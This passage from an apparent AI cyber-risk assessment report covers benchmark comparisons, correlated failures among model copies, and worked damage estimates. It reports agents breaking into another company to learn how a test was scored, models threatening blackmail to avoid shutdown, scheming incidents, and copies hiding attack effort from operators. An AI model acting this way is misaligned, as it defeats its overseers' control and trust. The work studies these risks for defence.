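RAND based its five levels on the assumption that skill, staff, time and money rise together. This is roughly true of human groups, but not of the better ARTEMIS version. Its full 16-hour run cost $944, within the budget RAND allows for an amateur, yet it outscored nine professionals.

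ARTEMIS was also weaker than the professionals at some tasks and stronger at others, which a single rating would hide. Eight of the professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical pages and reported only minor faults there. The professionals gave up on an old server when modern browsers refused to load its management page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

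An invented attack with three steps shows why this matters. A human group has a 60% chance of completing each step, and an AI system has chances of 95%, 95% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the whole attack are:

- Human group alone: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%
- AI system alone: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 9%
- AI system, with the group doing the third step: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 54%

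The system has a higher average than the group (67%) but is less likely to succeed alone, and the two together are more dangerous than either one. ARTEMIS might benefit from this kind of help, because when the researchers gave it hints, it found at least once each of the four flaws it had missed. It seems to have had more trouble noticing the flaws than exploiting them.

Tiers may also be becoming less useful for human attackers who use AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted up to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

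That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic can study only the people it catches, and the most capable state groups may avoid a company's servers. The evidence does support rating an attacker's skill with and without AI, and recording which steps each rating covers.

### Copies that fail together

Employees have different upbringings, interests and worries, so a large group of them is unlikely to make the same unusual mistake on the same day. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide. If each of 100 employees has an independent 5% chance of breaking a rule, about five will probably break it. If 100 copies have the same 5% chance but always behave alike, there is a 95% chance that none will break it and a 5% chance that all of them will. The average number of violations is the same, but a fault in the copies can stay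 hidden for a long time and then appear in all of them at once.

This weakens the common safeguard of having a second reviewer. Let p be the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful action, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes. Then:

P(both miss it) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions, the chance that both miss a given one is 1% when their mistakes are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. A small firm that uses one copy of a model to pay bills and another to check the payments may have much less protection than it thinks, because the two copies may make the same mistakes.

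The July attack is consistent with this worry. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and more than half of them joined in. But they were also reading the same messages, so it is unclear how much of their shared behaviour came from shared training. Copies of a model also don't always behave identically, because their output is partly random and each may have a different task. In AISI's tests, the same model finished a simulated attack in some runs and failed in others.

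Similarity between copies can also help defenders. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, running more copies won't get an attacker past it, and a developer that finds a fault in one copy can fix it in all of them.

### The state-backed group and the insider

A state-backed hacking group is a tempting comparison for an advanced AI system because both can work on many parts of a long operation at once. The list of work carries over fairly well, since either would have to study the target, get in and find the data. A rough estimate of the time required is:

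T = W / (N × V × F)

Here W is the number of hours of skilled human work the attack requires, N is the number of copies, V is their speed relative to a person, and F is the share of their effort that goes into the attack. Suppose an attack requires 10,000 hours of human work, and 50 copies each work ten times as fast as a person. If they do nothing else, they finish in 20 hours. If they can spend only 2% of their effort on it without their operators noticing, they need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

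The formula assumes that the work divides evenly and nobody has to wait, but 50 copies can't make a hospital employee open an email any sooner than one copy can.

The comparison is weakest on secrecy. State groups can remain in a network for months, helped by spies and by a government that protects them from arrest, while the July agents kept their access to Hugging Face's servers for only about two days.

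An insider is a better comparison for an agent that already has a login and its employer's trust. The usual controls on insiders, such as limited permissions and a second person's approval, apply to both. Background checks and signs of money trouble have no obvious equivalent for an AI system. Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching for agents that do far more than their task requires or use very advanced methods for a trivial purpose.

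*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested whether models would behave like malicious insiders. The models had access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers put the damaging information where the model would find it and left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The experiment shows that models could act this way under pressure, but not how often they would in an ordinary office. An assessor would also need to repeat it with a current model, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

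Bollinger and colleagues report some evidence from everyday use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, examined more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

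The human comparison can also lead an organisation to watch only for disloyalty. It would then miss both the Amazon agent, which had no grievance, and the imagined supply system in the defence ministry, which does harm while pursuing the targets it was given. The organisation also needs to watch its own staff, who may check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful.

### Does the choice formula fit?

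Quantal response, the choice formula for human attackers, assumes that the attacker's preferences stay fixed while the analyst collects data. A system's apparent preferences can change with one sentence in its prompt. The formula can allow for this if each utility depends on the context, c, which includes the prompt, the tools and the situation:

P(i, given c) = exp(λU_i(c)) / Σ exp(λU_j(c))

Suppose the agent that pays a small firm's bills receives one that exceeds its limit. It can ask the owner or split the payment. Under a cautious prompt, asking has a utility of 1 and splitting has a utility of 0. A prompt that stresses clearing every bill reverses them. With λ = 1, the formula gives:

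| Prompt | Asks the owner | Splits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 73% | 27% |
| Stresses clearing bills | 27% | 73% |
| Equal mix of both | 50% | 50% |

The agent has a clear tendency under each prompt, but an analyst who combined the two sets of results would get a figure that is wrong for both and conclude that the agent was indifferent or chose at random.

The formula is in one respect easier to apply to an AI system than to a person, because the assessor can repeat the same choice many times. An assessor can't ask a gang to choose between the same hospital and clinic 1,000 times, but can give an agent the same bill 1,000 times and estimate quite precisely how often it makes each choice. The estimate applies to that prompt and situation. To find out whether it applies more widely, the assessor could fit the formula to results from some prompts and test how well it predicts choices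 under others.

Language models use a formula of the same form to choose each small piece of text, with a setting called temperature that works like 1/λ. The formula might not fit their larger decisions, since a plan to attack a network may involve many thousands of these choices.

The formula also assigns no probability to options the analyst has not listed. A list for the July test might have included solving the task, giving up and stealing the flag, but probably not breaking into another company to learn about the scorer. Quantal response is therefore most useful for an agent with a few fixed choices, such as approving or querying a bill, and least useful for one that can write its own code and reach the internet.

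## Turning the description into a risk estimate and a decision

By this stage an assessor may know that a model can take over a simulated network and sometimes exceeds its instructions, and which attackers it would help most. To decide whether to release the model, someone also has to judge how much harm the release would cause. That depends partly on things no test of the model can measure, such as how many criminals are active and how much a successful attack costs the victim.

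### A worked example of misuse

The simplest method is to multiply:

expected damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The numbers below are invented. They describe ransomware attacks in one country before and after criminals get access to a new AI model.

| | Without AI | With AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 | 2 |
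| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $60 million | 6 |

The marginal risk is $50 million a year. Tests of the model mostly help estimate the third row. An assessor who changed only the chance of success would have estimated a new total of $20 million and missed the effect of more groups attacking more often.

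Simple subtraction gives inconsistent answers about how much each change contributes to the increase, because the answers depend on the order of the changes. If the 50 new groups arrive before anything else changes, they add $5 million. If they arrive last, they add $20 million, because by then each group attacks more often and succeeds more often. Logarithms give the same shares in any order, since ln 1.5 + ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 6. On that scale, the new groups account for about 23% of the increase, and the other two changes for about 39% each.

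### Replacing single values with ranges

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly, so the assessor should give each one a range. The last column shows how the $60 million estimate changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input, with AI | Low | Central | High | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 120 | 150 | 200 | $48 million to $80 million |
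| Attempts per group | 6 | 10 | 15 | $36 million to $90 million |
| Chance of success | 1% | 4% | 10% | $15 million to $150 million |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $30 million to $120 million |

The chance of success matters most. Multiplying all the low values gives $3.6 million and all the high values $600 million, but four extreme values are unlikely to occur together if the inputs are independent. Assessors usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times.

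This example is simple enough to calculate directly. If we treat each range as a 90% interval on a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it, the total has a median of about $46 million and a 90% interval of roughly $11 million to $197 million. The mean is higher, at about $68 million, because there is a small chance that several inputs are high at once.

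The calculation also shows what to investigate next. If better tests narrowed the chance of success to between 3% and 5%, the interval for the total would shrink to about $23–141 million. Learning that there are exactly 150 groups would barely change the interval.

An estimate like this can help the developer choose safeguards. If safeguards kept the model from four-fifths of the criminals, and the added damage fell in proportion, they would prevent $40 million of the $50 million. The developer could compare that with the cost of the safeguards and the inconvenience to security researchers who have good reasons to use the model.

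### A worked example of an agent acting uninstructed

When nobody has asked for the harm, the number of criminals drops out and the number of runs takes its place:

serious incidents per year = runs × rate of harmful action × chance that nobody stops it × chance of serious harm

A hypothetical software company runs a coding agent a million times a year. In one run in 10,000, the agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting files it should have left alone. Monitoring misses 10% of these actions, and 5% of the missed ones do serious harm. The expected number of serious incidents is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%.

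The rate of harmful action is the hardest part to establish. Three hundred test runs without a harmful action would still be consistent with a rate of 1%, which would mean 50 serious incidents a year. To support a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 such runs, and the agent would have to behave in real use as it did in the tests.

The 10% estimate of the chance that nobody stops the agent may also be too low. If the company tested its monitoring on honest mistakes, the estimate might not apply to an agent that hides what it is doing.

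### When many runs fail together

An average of 0.5 incidents a year can describe two different situations. In one, harmful actions occur independently at a steady rate. In the other, the agent is harmless in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a faulty update makes it act harmfully in 1% of its runs.

| | Independent runs | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of serious incidents per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
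| Chance of at least one | 39% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.02% | 1% |
| Chance of 20 or more | Practically zero | 1% |

The shared fault makes a year with any incident much less likely, but it makes a disastrous year more than 50 times as likely if five incidents count as a disaster. In general, the variance of the number of harmful actions is:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of runs, p is the average rate of harmful action, and ρ is the correlation between any two runs. With a million runs and a rate of one in 10,000, the company should expect 100 harmful actions a year in both cases. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 10 if the runs are independent and about 995 with the shared fault. The correlation in the second case is only about 0.01, but it has a large effect because there are a million runs.

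The company could not predict the faulty update from 30,000 clean runs before it. The company might therefore gain more from introducing each update gradually. If it noticed the fault after 10,000 runs and stopped all further runs, it should expect 0.5 serious incidents from the update instead of 50.

### How SaferAI estimates the cost of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same multiplication to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its lead authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and use RAND's five levels to describe the attackers.

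Their most detailed scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They estimate that before AI, ten professional gangs each attempted 200 attacks a year. To find the chance that an attack succeeds, they use the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and estimate the probability that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did.

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
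| Break in through a public-facing application | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Control the malware from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypt the firm's files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

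Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. The ransom adds only about $165,000 on average, because the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay. The estimate for the whole scenario is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

As a check, Murray and colleagues used these figures to calculate the criminals' income. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned at that rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the estimate of ransom income, but errors in the number of attacks and the success rate could cancel each other out.

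The step probabilities also show why a high test score may have a limited effect on an attack's overall chance of success. If a model guaranteed success at running malicious code and gaining an administrator's powers, that chance would rise from 6.4% to about 18%, and the attack would still usually fail at one of the other steps.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers turned test results into new values for these steps. They used Cybench, which contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as "If the criminals had a model that could solve every task up to this one, how likely would they be to break in?"

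They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements and answered again. The ransomware scenario had ten uncertain inputs, each with five tasks, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's article explaining the project, puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

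Repeating the exercise for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of criminals and the damage were up to 70% lower. The model's and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

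The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large firms. The AI estimators' explanation for the reductions was that the tools of the time might slow attackers down or mislead them. The researchers also found a statistical cause. The estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI would make these attacks less damaging.

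The human experts made odd choices too. One estimated an input's value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

The link between the tests and the attacks is the weakest part of the method. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate the effect of AI on ransom negotiations because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on a victim. They acknowledge that neither set of tasks is a good fit. An earlier SaferAI-style proposal, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), noted that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out ransomware attacks by itself.

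Benchmarks also stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to that point, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos was at exploiting flaws. A risk estimate based on such tests could stay the same even as models became more dangerous.

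Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The comparisons may be more useful than the totals. In the ransomware scenario, for instance, criminals without AI were more likely to fail at gaining administrator privileges than at moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving between machines, which might affect where a firm spends its security budget.

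### Orders of magnitude in place of exact figures

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades to study nuclear plants and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each event, often from the failure records of parts such as valves and pumps. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in a new way, as the agents did in July when they broke into another company to learn how a test was scored.

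*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. If an assessor judged that an event had a 1% to 10% chance of happening in a year and would do $10 million to $100 million of damage, the expected loss would be between $100,000 and $10 million a year. That range is wide, but an exact figure would suggest knowledge that the assessor doesn't have.

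The framework has three main parts:

- **Finding hazards.** Assessors work through a list of the system's features, including its capabilities, its knowledge and its affordances, along with the parts of society it could affect. This makes them less likely to consider only the dangers people already talk about.
- **Tracing pathways.** They work forwards from a feature to the harm it could cause, and backwards from a harm to the features that would make it possible.
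- **Recording uncertainty.** They break complicated scenarios into smaller parts, compare each part with reference examples and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

A workbook combines the results into a "report card". The framework may be better than SaferAI's method for finding neglected dangers, because it doesn't start from a short list of known attacks as SaferAI's scenarios do. SaferAI's method shows more clearly how much a particular step contributes.

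### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly make decisions differently, by defining a capability threshold (a level of ability at which they will add safeguards or withhold a model) and then judging whether a new model has reached it.

For example, OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones.

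| | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 | A risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step | Ability to help make known or new weapons | Harm expected over a period |
| Form of the answer | Reached | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | A range of damage or deaths |
| Number of people who would attempt the harm | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold | Has to be estimated |
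| Effect of safeguards | Considered separately | Considered separately | Can be part of the calculation |

With a threshold, OpenAI could decide that Astra's abilities called for stronger protection without first estimating how many criminals would try to use it. For biological weapons, the number of serious attempts is so small and so poorly known that estimates might vary by a factor of 1,000. A threshold also lets staff know in advance what result should prompt action.

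But reaching a threshold doesn't establish how much danger remains after the company adds safeguards. Two models that fall short of CB-2 would receive the same result even if one missed it only narrowly. Wording such as "meaningful" help leaves room for interpretation, and a company can revise a threshold it finds inconvenient.

Some laws and regulations define limits by the harm itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by outcomes of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But it applies to risks that could "plausibly contribute" to such an event, so a company still has to decide how likely that contribution must be for a risk to count.

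### Are the numbers just guesswork?

The estimates rest largely on expert judgment because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data connect a benchmark score with the change in any of their inputs. The danger is that someone will remember "$102 million" and forget how wide the ranges were.

SaferAI's main reply is that thresholds also rest on guesses, but leave them unstated. Suppose a company would accept up to $20 million of additional damage a year, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. If the company releases a model, it is betting that the model will lead to no more than 20 additional successful attacks a year, even if its staff have discussed only whether the model's help is "meaningful". If it writes its figures down, an outside expert can say that the estimated number of attackers is too low or the estimated damage too high.

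*Quantitative AI risk assessment* supports this with the history of nuclear safety. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures that regulators regularly discussed, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events the same year.

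This supports writing the guesses down but gives little reason to trust the total. A commenter on the article argued that it would be better to show experts the model and ask them directly how much damage they expect. Experts answering that question can allow for anything they consider important, including factors the multiplication leaves out, such as criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack and victims improving their defences in response.

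Either effect could greatly change the estimate in the first worked example. If the profits attracted 300 groups instead of 150, the expected damage would double to $120 million. If firms improved their security enough to reduce the chance of success from 4% to 1%, the expected damage would fall to $15 million.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when answering a broad one. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. But it conceded that combining the parts might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions, and it had not compared the two methods on AI risk. Asking experts for the total as well would make sense, as would investigating any large difference between their answer and the calculated total.

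Detailed calculation is harder to justify for loss of control because there are so few past cases to use as a baseline. SaferAI said it was pursuing a more qualitative approach for this risk. The coding-agent example partly avoids the problem because it counts a common, observable kind of failure, but nobody could fill in the same formula with any confidence for an AI system that escapes and keeps running.

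### What the risk models still lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain what prevents these methods from being used routinely. Some of its authors developed the SaferAI and probabilistic methods, so the criticisms come partly from supporters.

The most serious gap is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the worst AI disasters have not happened, and records of cyberattacks are incomplete. SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model when the whole cannot be tested. For example, an uplift trial could show whether experts correctly estimated how much AI helps beginners with one step.

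Estimating what attackers could do without AI will also become harder, because new records will no longer provide a baseline once most criminals use AI. Researchers may then have to recruit people to attempt the work without it.

Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. In the first worked example, perfect correlation between the four inputs would widen the 90% interval from $11–197 million to $3.6–600 million and raise the mean from $68 million to about $156 million. Estimating the correlations takes a lot of work because each pair of inputs needs one, so five inputs require ten estimates and ten inputs require 45.

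Defenders also mostly stay the same in these models. An attack may last for weeks, during which the victim's staff respond and the attackers change their methods. Over a year, firms may use AI to find and fix their own flaws. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, but they can't test that assumption with their model.

Another problem is that nine scenarios can't include every kind of cyberattack, so adding up their damage gives something closer to a lower limit than a total. A lower limit may be enough to show that a safeguard is worth its cost, but not that a model is safe enough to release, because the missing scenarios might contain most of the risk. Work on biological weapons and loss of control also lacks a shared catalogue of steps like the one MITRE ATT&CK provides for cyberattacks.

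Using language models as experts is partly circular, since the same kind of system is both the subject of the assessment and the source of the estimates. A future model might have a reason to make the risk look small. Human experts should at least check the inputs that affect the result most.

The workshop participants broadly favoured building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, even though both models show that stronger identity checks would help more than a new filter. A developer could reasonably act on that ranking. If the rankings differed too, the developer would next investigate the assumption that caused the difference.

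Participants also generally agreed that updates should be prompted by new evidence as well as by a fixed schedule. This requires assessors to list each assumption with its source and their confidence in it. SaferAI's ransomware estimate, for example, would clearly need to be redone if an AI model solved the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, because the estimate doesn't cover any higher level of ability.
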